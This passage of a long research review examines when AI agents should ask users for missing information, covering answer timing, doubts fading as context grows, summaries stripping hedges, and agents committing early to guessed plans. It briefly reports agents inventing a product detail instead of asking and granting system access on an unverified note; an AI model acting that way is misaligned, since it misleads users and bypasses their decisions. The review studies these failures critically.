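The figures for wasted work are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Pro, wasted steps rose from 0.7 when the answer came at 10% to 5.0 at the midpoint and 10.4 at 90%. Agents still benefited from the answer after wasting about ten steps, which is closer to the "redo" column than to the bound. On MCP-Atlas, 49% of the steps before a midpoint answer were wasted. If that share stood for C(t), an answer about the goal could have kept about half of its 40-point gain under the bound, but it kept only 4 points. The comparison is rough because the 49%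 covers every kind of gap. Even so, on these short tasks something besides lost steps made late answers hard to use.

### Whether late answers do harm

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that an answer of any type after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Of the 22 results in their table for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a run, twelve are better than with no answer, four are equal and six are worse. All eight results on SWE-Bench Pro are better.

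Four of the six worse results are within 4 percentage points of the success rate with no answer. The fifth, for background knowledge on MCP-Atlas at 70%, depends on one pair out of five. The sixth is for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, where 7 of 28 pairs succeeded, compared with about nine at the no-answer rate.

In principle, a free answer can't hurt an agent that uses it well, since the agent could always ignore it, but real agents can mishandle one. Gulati and colleagues describe a budget report for which the models learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. The models tried to rescale the finished tables, sometimes introduced rounding errors, and scored lower on intermediate checkpoints than without the message. Such harm from late answers was the exception in this experiment.

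The paper's statistical test can't settle whether a late question is still worth asking. It checked only for improvement over no answer, and the latest significant gain came 30% of the way through a run, for missing goals and constraints in the tasks where missing information is most damaging. With samples this small, the lack of a significant gain at 50% or 70% is weak evidence that there was none.

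The samples may be smaller than they look. Thirty tasks and three models give at most 90 task-model pairs on TheAgentCompany, but the table's rows add up to 130. On SWE-Bench Pro the rows add up to 88, though only 54 pairs are possible. Although Gulati and colleagues write that they assigned each pair to a single type of gap, some pairs were presumably counted more than once. On MCP-Atlas they left out pairs in which a run failed to complete, which reduced the sample from 144 pairs to 74.

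In several SWE-Bench Pro cells, models that got the fact in a separate message did better than models that had it in the request all along (100% against 83% for inputs at 10%). Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance and to a separate message being more noticeable than the same words in a long request. If the second explanation is right, part of the gain from late answers on this benchmark comes from emphasis.

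They also argue that the effects of timing depend on the task rather than the model, because the models' results correlate strongly (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany). But this correlation would also be high if all the models passed the easy tasks and failed the hard ones, regardless of when they received the answer, so it is poor evidence about timing.

### Comparing supplied answers with real questions

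The second headline claim, that no leading model asks within the best window, comes from comparing the 300 unscripted sessions with the curves from the timed answers. In those sessions, the two models that asked did so at or shortly before the midpoint on average. According to the paper, answers about inputs keep their value until roughly then, so this timing is late only for questions about goals.

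The sessions probably don't show agents missing the best time to ask, because they all took place on TheAgentCompany. With full information, models succeeded in at most 29% of pairs there, and answers about goals made no reliable difference at any point, so that benchmark has no best time to ask. The steep decline in the value of answers about goals comes from MCP-Atlas, where nobody recorded when agents ask unprompted.

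The two sets of percentages also have different denominators. The harness timed supplied answers as a percentage of the run's expected length, and natural questions as a percentage of its actual length. If a task normally takes 20 steps and an agent asks at step 4 and gives up at step 8, its question comes at 20% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

The percentage scale is also coarse on short tasks. MCP-Atlas runs take 6 to 20 steps, and the harness rounded each point down to a whole step, with a minimum of step 1. The 10% point was therefore step 1 in every run shorter than 20 steps, and the 30% point was also step 1 in a six-step run. A few code repairs took only one step with full information, so all five points fell on step 1.

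A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured the value of being told something, which may differ from the value of asking. Agents had no way to ask and perhaps no idea that anything was missing. An agent that suspects a gap can keep its options open, for example by writing code that works for either kind of quarter until the reply comes. Gulati and colleagues treat their curves as upper limits on the value of an answer, but the curves could be too low for such an agent. Every fact was also missing from the start, so the results don't cover gaps that first appear late in a run.

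### Why not ask everything at the start

If answers lose value over time, an agent could ask all its questions in one message before it begins. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested when this works. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 puzzles in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, most of them with a known number of missing facts. The model can request facts over several turns and has to decide when it has enough. The main measure is whether the facts it collected determine the answer, whether or not it then answers correctly.

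On the logic and gene-regulation puzzles, models often collected more of what they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once. Huang and colleagues give a medical example that shows why. A patient has arm pain, and the model asks where it is worst. The patient says the hand, so the model asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and then whether they click or catch when they bend. Those last two questions would make little sense if the patient had said the elbow.

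Models are also bad at judging how much they don't know. In the logic puzzles with two missing facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it, so a model that plans a single batch of questions will tend to ask too few. Asking further questions made up for some of this. Twelve of 14 models collected enough information nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) when their first question missed but their second hit a needed fact as when their first question was right. In the puzzles with more missing facts, models that took more turns also collected enough information more often.

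Simple school mathematics was an exception. Models that could ask only one question per turn often stopped early and guessed, and did worse than when they could ask several at once, so spreading questions out helps only if the model keeps asking.

None of these puzzles involves work between questions, so asking late wastes nothing. In practice, the advantage of asking in sequence has to be weighed against the rework that builds up in the meantime. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 software projects based on real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The researchers had agents question a simulated client over several rounds before writing any code, because clients may not be able to keep answering throughout a long project. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the projects. No agent could ask questions once it started coding,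 so this result can't show whether a later question would have helped.

Li and colleagues also looked at the conversations between the human clients and freelancers behind these jobs. In conversations where requirements came out after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements emerged in the first quarter. Competent people, then, settle most matters early, but almost a third of these requirements emerged later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers started coding.

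A third consideration is that the agent may be able to find the answer without help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search for a missing fact, ask for it, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's files contain the exchange-rate rule, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the rule is in the files, so the next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point asking becomes the better choice, so a sensible agent with a single missing fact becomes more likely to ask as its searches fail.

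Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work can be better off asking sooner, since it can do that work while it waits. They assume that the agent knows these probabilities and that answers are always right. Their model includes delay but not wasted work, so it leaves out the main harm of asking late about the quarter.

### How often a cautious agent must ask

Theorists have studied the related question of whether an agent that learns from a human mentor can safely ask less and less over much longer periods. In this work, the mentor chooses or demonstrates an action rather than supplying a missing fact.

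*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for which a late question is still worth asking. The agent holds many models of how the world might work and considers only the most probable ones, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Before each step, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in them, to estimate how well the mentor would do. It hands the decision to the mentor if that estimate beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case has no value.

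Cohen and Hutter study an agent whose rule for asking a mentor is close to asking only when the value of information is high enough. They prove that the chance of asking falls to zero over time, because the agent's own plan eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the models the agent started with, and that its rewards stay above some minimum. The result covers only the limit of an endless run, and the agent would in general be impossibly slow to compute.

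*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a less reassuring result. It studies an agent that tries to get through a whole run without causing irreparable harm, when every action has some chance of causing it. The paper proves that if the number of questions the agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

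An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. An agent takes 100,000 steps and meets 1,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other causes a disaster once in 4,000 uses on average. Learning the safe action for one kind doesn't help the agent find it for any other. If the agent has asked about only a few kinds, it picks the wrong action in about half of its steps. Each mistake is unlikely to cause a disaster, but 50,000 of them would cause 12.5 on average, and the chance of having no disasters is about four in a million.

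Gulati and colleagues cite this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. In the same paper, Plaut and colleagues also prove that the asking rate can safely shrink towards zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples, and if advice for one situation is still nearly safe in a similar one. Their agent asks whenever its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is now considering. Otherwise it follows what it has learned, and occasionally asks at random as a check.

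A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends this to agents that must also perform well and whose actions affect what happens to them later. The theorem guarantees only a very slow decline in how often the agent asks. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions grows in proportion to T^(21/22) for a run of T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that would allow questions at 81% of the steps in a run of 100 and at 53% in a run of a million. An actual agent might ask far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it could do so safely in a run of a few hundred steps. The agent also needs a perfect sense of which situations are unfamiliar, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build that.

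In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks less often because fewer situations are new to it, and the number of steps it has taken doesn't matter in itself. In the quarterly report, once the agent has the answer "fiscal", it knows which period to use for every later table and chart, and it is right not to ask again. The sales in euros at step 14 are a new kind of situation, so it should ask about them.

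## Early doubts that fade as the context grows

Suppose that at step 2 of the quarterly report the agent notes in its reasoning that "Q1" is ambiguous and may mean a fiscal quarter, but puts off asking the user. On the dilution account, the note makes up less and less of the text the model reads as query results, code and error messages accumulate. By step 20 it hardly affects the choice of action, so the agent draws the charts without asking. An instruction such as "check with me if anything is unclear" could lose influence in the same way.

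A doubt can lose its influence by three routes, and each leaves a different context behind.

| Route | What the context contains about the quarter at step 20 |
|---|---|
| The text is still there but gets less weight | "Q1 may be fiscal, confirm with user", followed by 40,000 tokens of other material |
| The agent repeats its guess without the hedge | The same note, plus a dozen later mentions of "Q1 (January–March)" |
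| A summary leaves the doubt out | "Revenue table for January–March finished. Next: charts." |

No published experiment seems to have introduced an unresolved doubt early in a run and then checked whether the agent asked about it later. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of formatting rules, stated confidence and the rewriting of hedged text. It can show ways an early doubt could fade, but not how much of a late decline in questions they would explain.

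Agents lose track of early instructions in long tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models and lengthened the tasks in a controlled way. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, came to dominate. In one example, an agent couldn't find a product detail because the website didn't have it, so it made up a plausible value instead of asking for clarification. A language model labeled the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a pilot set of 40 runs. But longer tasks also contain more constraints to forget, so these results can't show that any single constraint loses influence as it gets further back in the context.

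### Doubts that are still in the context

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the rest. Suppose the note about the quarter takes up 30 tokens and the model gives each of them 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the note gets 43% of the total weight. In a context of 40,000 tokens, it gets less than 4%.

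These numbers are invented, and real models compute many such sets of weights at once. If the model gave each token of the note 5,000 times the ordinary weight, the note would still get 79% of the total at 40,000 tokens. A long context makes it easier for a doubt to fade, but a model that has learned to pick out what matters could keep giving it weight.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, April 2026) measures how well models keep to early instructions as an ordinary conversation gets longer, using 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helps debug a web application. At turn 2 (a turn is one user message and everything the model does in response), it reads a file containing eight formatting rules. Three require something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbid something, such as bullet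 points. The user makes a few specific requests, then only tells the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks it against the rules.

The table shows how often the model Mistral Large 3 followed five of the rules when Gamage added nothing to the conversation.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
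|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set tag | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

Gamage's conclusion that models stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements as conversations grow is broader than the data support. In Mistral Large 3, compliance fell much for only two of the five prohibitions. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but more than half of the reports at every depth also lacked the required closing tag. Google's Gemma 4 broke no rules in these conversations, so the decline isn't an unavoidable result of length.

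To separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the amount of text, Gamage repeated the trials with about 10,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions in the context. Across 4,004 trials, failures rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns made no detectable difference (p = 0.78). If asking for help behaves like following these rules, any decline in asking should depend on context length rather than step count.

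Gamage's own padding test complicates that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also ran with neutral tool descriptions in place of the original descriptions of cloud-computing tools. The neutral text was somewhat longer, but it reproduced only 38% of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The content of the added text seems to have mattered more than its length. Perhaps models give more weight to descriptions of tools that look useful for the task than to filler.

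The padding test didn't include Mistral Large 3, which showed the clearest decline, but the model was run with and without the extra tool descriptions. At turn 5 the descriptions cut compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. At turns 10, 13 and 25 they made no difference, and at turns 16 and 20 compliance was slightly higher with them. If the number of tokens alone caused the decline, the 10,000 tokens of descriptions should also have lowered compliance at turn 10, when the model still followed the rule half the time.

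Gamage also suggests that copying, rather than dilution, may explain the results. The incident number appears in all of the model's earlier responses, so the model can copy it. While the model obeys the ban on bullet lists, it has no list to copy, but once it writes one, it can copy that too. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The effective sample is also smaller than the trial count. Without added text, the 30 trials at each depth were close to repeats of one conversation, because they all used the same script, the same canned tool results and the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

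### Whether an instruction to ask would last

"Ask when unsure" requires an action, so by Gamage's division it should persist. But in that study, the required items were due in every response, and the model could see its own past compliance each time. An instruction to ask may apply only once in 30 steps, at an unpredictable point, and until then the record contains no examples of the agent following it. When it does apply, it resembles a ban, because the agent has to stop what it is doing and is forbidden to guess and carry on.

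Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later. Someone who means to give a colleague a message can forget when the colleague walks in, especially when busy, and still be able to recite the message afterwards. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for a similar pattern in three older models: o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained a writing task with a formatting instruction. Mittal appended a second task, such as a trivia question, some arithmetic or an article to summarise, and checked whether the model still followed the instruction.

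Without the second task, the models followed 86% to 89% of the instructions. With it, compliance fell in every condition, by as much as 19.5 points. Compliance with the instruction to end the response with an exact phrase fell sharply, dropping by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17 points in the other two models when the second task was an arithmetic problem. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall at all.

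For prohibitions, this is the opposite of Gamage's result. Mittal argues that a ban applies to every word the model writes, so it is always in use, while a closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of tokens of other work. That may be true within a single response but not over 25 turns. The studies agree more on actions that come last, since the requirement that Qwen 3.5 kept breaking in Gamage's trials was also the one due at the end of the response.

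Mittal's result has a more mundane explanation, though. The second task came after the original request, so a model could reasonably end its essay with the required phrase and then do the arithmetic, which the checker would count as forgetting. When the prompt had only one task, a prominent instruction and a reminder at the end, compliance was at least 90% in every condition. The clearer wording may have helped as much as the reminder. Mittal also used only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the size of any single drop is uncertain.

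Neither study tested an instruction to ask for help, but such an instruction resembles the rules that failed. It has to override a habit, as the ban on bullet points did, and it applies late, as the closing phrase did. I therefore expect it to be fragile, but that is a guess from two imperfect analogies.

### How stated confidence changes during a run

If doubts faded just because the context grew, an agent's confidence should rise in every run, whether or not the run was going well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Five models with downloadable weights searched the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls. The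 harness never shortened the context, so it kept every earlier statement.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates runs that end in a right answer from runs that end in a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose two successful runs have confidences of 90 and 60, and two failed runs have 70 and 50. The successful run has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs (90 against 70, 90 against 50, and 60 against 50), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

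| Model | Research tasks: halfway | Research tasks: end | Coding tasks: halfway | Coding tasks: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |

On the research tasks, stated confidence averaged 0.60 at the halfway point and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words did no better at halfway, and neither did combinations of all the signals. An agent that asked for help at the halfway point whenever its confidence was below 80 would have asked in 62% of the runs that failed. But only 68% of its questions would have come in those runs, compared with 62% if it had asked at random.

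The changes in confidence don't fit a general loss of doubt. In successful runs, final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run. In failed runs it was 6 points below, so agents heading for a wrong answer became slightly more doubtful. Across all runs, average confidence fell from 77% at the midpoint to 65% at the end. That fall doesn't quite fit the other figures, since a rise of 15 points in about a third of runs and a fall of 6 in the rest would leave the average roughly unchanged. The figures may cover different sets of runs.

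Li and colleagues explain the weak early signal by path switching, where an agent drops one line of search and starts another. They looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with 8.5 per run on average. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches while it tried different combinations of clues, but it finished at 95 after finding the right person. Its early doubts were about searches it soon abandoned, so they were a poor guide to the final answer.

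An early doubt can disappear for a good reason, which matters for the dilution account. If the agent has dropped the approach it was unsure about, it no longer needs to ask about it. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the agent last switched approaches and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after. Path switching predicts this rise, but the agent also has more evidence later in the run, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

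Switching is less common when early choices have lasting effects. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, half of the runs contained a switch, and confidence at the midpoint predicted the result better, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. The quarterly report is more like these tasks than like a web search, because the agent's early doubt about the quarter is about a choice that everything afterwards depends on. Losing that doubt would therefore do more harm than losing a doubt about a search term.

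In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely the current step was to bring in useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. It is hardly surprising that these ratings predicted the outcome poorly at the midpoint. Two other versions did ask about the final answer and gave the same pattern, but the researchers tried them with only one model on two benchmarks. The agents also had nobody to ask for help. Unlike ordinary harnesses, the study's harness made them reconsider their confidence at every step, which may have made their doubts last longer.

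One small test suggests that the record of a run can contain warning signs that the agent's confidence doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. At the midpoint, GLM-5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. GLM-5.1 may just be a better judge, so repeating the test with GLM-4.7 as the reader would better show whether the agent missed signs it could have used.

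### Guesses that lose their hedges

An agent's own writing can also obscure an early doubt faster than tool results do. At step 2 the agent writes "assuming calendar quarters for now". At step 8 it saves a file with "q1_jan_mar" in its name, and at step 18 it titles a table "Q1 revenue, January–March". By step 26 the context contains one tentative mention of the choice and many that treat it as settled, all based on the same guess.

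Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) call this a spiral in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. Once an agent acts on a belief it is unsure of, the action enters the record, and the agent treats it as fact in later steps. To counter this, they had agents record a confidence score and the reasons for it at each step, and kept both in memory. The average gap between final confidence and actual success shrank from 31 to 11 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 34 to 19 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

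Written doubts therefore do affect an agent's later judgment if they stay in the record, but the size of the effect is harder to gauge. Another measure, the Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates good runs from bad ones, improved much less (from 0.258 to 0.220 on ALFWorld, where lower is better). Much of the gain may have come from agents becoming less confident overall.

Hedges also disappear when a model rewrites a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes a model turning a tentative reading of a medical scan into a definite conclusion. Most of the models in that study tended to make text sound more certain. Most of the change came in the first rewrite for scientific text, but it built up over repeated rewrites for medical text. The medical pattern is closer to what would happen to an agent's guess as it passes through notes, file names and headings.

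Summaries can lose much of the uncertainty in their sources. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models keep the uncertainty of diagnoses when they summarise clinical notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 included 55% of the uncertain diagnoses in its summaries and preserved the uncertainty in 43% of those, so only about a quarter of the original diagnoses were still presented as uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had similar results. When the models changed the degree of certainty, they almost always turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. With a prompt that warned against this, Claude Haiku 4.5 included 68% of the uncertain diagnoses and preserved the uncertainty in 63% of those.

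*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges but made formal ones relatively more common. The doubts in an agent's reasoning are often informal, such as "hmm, could be fiscal", so summaries may remove them too.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a lost hedge leads to fewer requests for help. An agent had to grant or deny requests for access to a system, or escalate them if it couldn't reliably decide. Its only information about a user named Alice was a short note that wrongly described her as an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, all five models granted 81% of the requests. When it described her as "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, and the three other models granted between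 24% and 40%.

Kwon then looked at two products, mem0 and LangMem, that condense conversations into short facts for an agent to use later. Both turned hedged remarks into flat statements. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker's uncertainty raised the share of requests that the agent escalated from 35% to 70% and cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%, though only the wording of the stored notes had changed. The scenarios were small and artificial, and each tested a single decision rather than a long run. Still, the result shows that a missing hedge makes an agent less likely to hand over a decision, as the dilution account requires.

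Keeping the hedge doesn't always make a model more cautious. Four of the five models granted as many requests after a statement with the word "reportedly" as they did after a flat statement. Kwon read the reasons that three models gave for granting access in such cases. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the hedge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases, noting that nobody had verified the information, but still granted access.

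### Doubts that a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove a doubt entirely. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that most popular agents compact their context much as Codex does, by giving the model a fixed instruction to summarise the history. Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs.

That instruction partly determines what survives. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the one from Codex, which covers progress and key decisions, important context, constraints and user preferences, the remaining work, and any critical data, but not open questions or unconfirmed assumptions. In the quarterly report, the choice of January–March would fit under "key decisions", but the doubt about it has no obvious place. The model could still list "confirm the quarter with the user" among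 the next steps, but it would have to do so unprompted. The text that introduces the summary also includes an instruction to build on the work already done, which does little to encourage the model to reopen a choice that looks settled.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. "Ask me before you choose a reporting period" is an instruction about how to work. On a coding benchmark, the losses grew with each compaction, yet scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction at different points. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect that an agent had lost its instruction to ask.

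Whether a caveat survives also depends on the summary's length limit and how the agent phrased the caveat. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims, each with a caveat about its source and reliability, and had a model compress each one together with seven unrelated notes into 25 or 12 words. Another model then judged whether the result still presented the claim as uncertain. Caveats in brackets survived 14% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same caveats were in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", the rates were 30% and 56%.

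At the 25-word limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped about half of the claims with bracketed caveats and stored another 28% as plain facts. Storing them as plain facts is worse for an agent, because it may look into what Q1 means if the summary leaves that out, but has no reason to if the summary states that "Q1 means January–March". These limits are far tighter than those of an ordinary compaction summary. In an earlier round with more room, the strongest model kept every caveat, so the percentages shouldn't be read as typical loss rates.

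Repeated summaries are also erratic. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a very long run in which the harness kept putting the same facts into the context that the agent was about to summarise. The first three summaries contained none of these facts, 53 of the next 63 included them, and then 72 in a row left them out. The researchers didn't predict the change and can't fully explain it. This is only one run, but it is a reason not to assume that something will survive the next summary because it survived several earlier ones.

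Some agents rewrite their memory at every step instead of waiting for a threshold, and they can lose information very quickly. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small web-browsing agents of this kind and measured how long their memory kept a website's feedback after an invalid action. The feedback remained in 26% of runs after two steps and in fewer than 1% after five. Dropping it often wasn't sensible, though it could be once the agent had found another way. After the first rejection, these agents repeated the same invalid action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add to their notes.

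The website will reject an invalid action again, so an agent that forgets the feedback can relearn it, but an agent that charts the wrong quarter gets no error. It might still rediscover the ambiguity if it reopens the sales table at step 20, because the table still has both columns. A user's request to confirm the period before making the chart exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it once a summary leaves it out.

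## Commitment to an earlier plan

An agent may still have its early doubt in the context and not ask, because it has already chosen an answer itself. In the quarterly report example, the fiscal-period column in the sales table makes the agent wonder at step 2 which quarter the user means. At step 8, it fetches the January–March sales. After that, it may dismiss the column as a detail for the accountants, even though the entries haven't changed.

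*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an extreme form of this, an "aggressive" planner that fills in every missing fact with an assumed value and plans all the way to the goal. It replans only when the environment rejects one of its actions. The environment would not reject a chart of the wrong quarter, so a planner like this would finish the report without reconsidering its plan.

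Agents can also dismiss doubts that come up later. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, that concluded from its own synthetic data that no model could exceed 85% accuracy. The agent considered whether the synthetic data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for irrelevant reasons. It had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data.

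Agents can also have the right evidence for a long time without using it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments to find the fault in an organism. Before settling on a diagnosis, they found evidence that distinguished the true fault from an alternative in 91% of sessions, and they typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing it. They got the diagnosis right in 30% of those sessions. Some may have misunderstood the evidence rather than stuck to a theory, but they did not get it too late to use it.

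### Three reasons for keeping a plan

An agent may keep using January–March at step 18 for three different reasons, and its behavior looks the same in each case. It may have weighed the work it would have to redo and decided against redoing it. It may prefer calendar quarters because it encountered that interpretation first, which psychologists call anchoring. Or it may keep them because it has already spent 16 steps on them. This is the sunk-cost effect, in which past effort influences a decision even though no decision can recover it.

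Refusing to redo work can be sensible. Suppose that by step 18 the agent has seen hints that make calendar quarters 85% likely. Switching would mean redoing 16 steps to get a report that is probably wrong, so it should keep its plan. But asking would still be worth 0.15 × (100 − 16) = 12.6 points, on the earlier assumptions that a correct report is worth 100 points and each redone step loses one. If the interruption loses 5 points, the agent should skip asking only when it puts the chance of fiscal quarters below about 6%. So even when the work already done is a good reason not to switch on a hunch, the agent should usually still ask.

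To tell the three agents apart, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time.

| Why the agent keeps January–March | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work takes too many steps | Add a tool that rebuilds the report for another period in one step | The agent switches as soon as the evidence favours fiscal quarters |
| It met that reading first | Swap the order of the two date columns before any work begins | The agent's preference swaps too |
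| It has already spent effort on it | Delete the finished work, so that either reading needs the same steps from here on | The agent is more attached after losing 25 steps than after losing 5 |

The test for past effort is confounded because a run with 25 lost steps also has more text about January–March in its context, and that text could sway the agent even if the lost effort did not. Describing the same work as a colleague's would help separate the two effects, since people are most prone to persist with a failing plan when they chose it themselves.

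### Whether runs settle early

If agents ask for help less often late in a run because they have committed to a plan, they should settle on an approach well before the run ends. Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this inside a model in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, attempt 100 questions from HotpotQA ten times each, with tools for searching and retrieving documents. HotpotQA is a set of questions about facts in different documents. The runs took about 12 steps on average.

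At each layer, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state at the end of step 4 in every run. For each question, they compared the hidden states of all 45 pairs of its ten runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They then averaged the 45 results, and they take a high average as a sign of what they call representational commitment.

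They then measured how much the ten runs differed in length, as the standard deviation of the step counts divided by their mean. Similarity at step 4 had a correlation of −0.35 with this measure, so when a question's runs were more alike inside the model a third of the way through, they tended to end up closer in length. The link is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation, but it also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

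Much of the link between hidden states and behavior arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and also behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better (−0.63) than the hidden states did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for that text, the hidden states predicted almost nothing. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and −0.02 on hard ones, where an agent would have most reason to ask for help.

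The measure also can't separate sound choices from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the model nearly always got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups' scores overlapped. When Mehta and Datta told the agent after three steps to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length but were no more accurate.

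The study shows that runs often settle early. It doesn't show that they settle wrongly, or that settling makes an agent less willing to ask for help, since the agent had nobody to ask. Mehta and Datta point out that they never observed an agent turning down a correction.

Agents also often change plans rather than settle on one. The work on stated confidence found that agents changed their line of search in 87% of BrowseComp runs. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that changing direction helps when agents also have a definite target. Agents succeeded in 25% of BrowseComp runs where they concentrated on specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and in 26% of runs where they changed direction often but searched only for broad clues. They succeeded most often when they concentrated on specific candidates and changed direction often. These are correlations,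 and the difficulty of the question may affect both how agents search and whether they succeed.

### First results and dead ends

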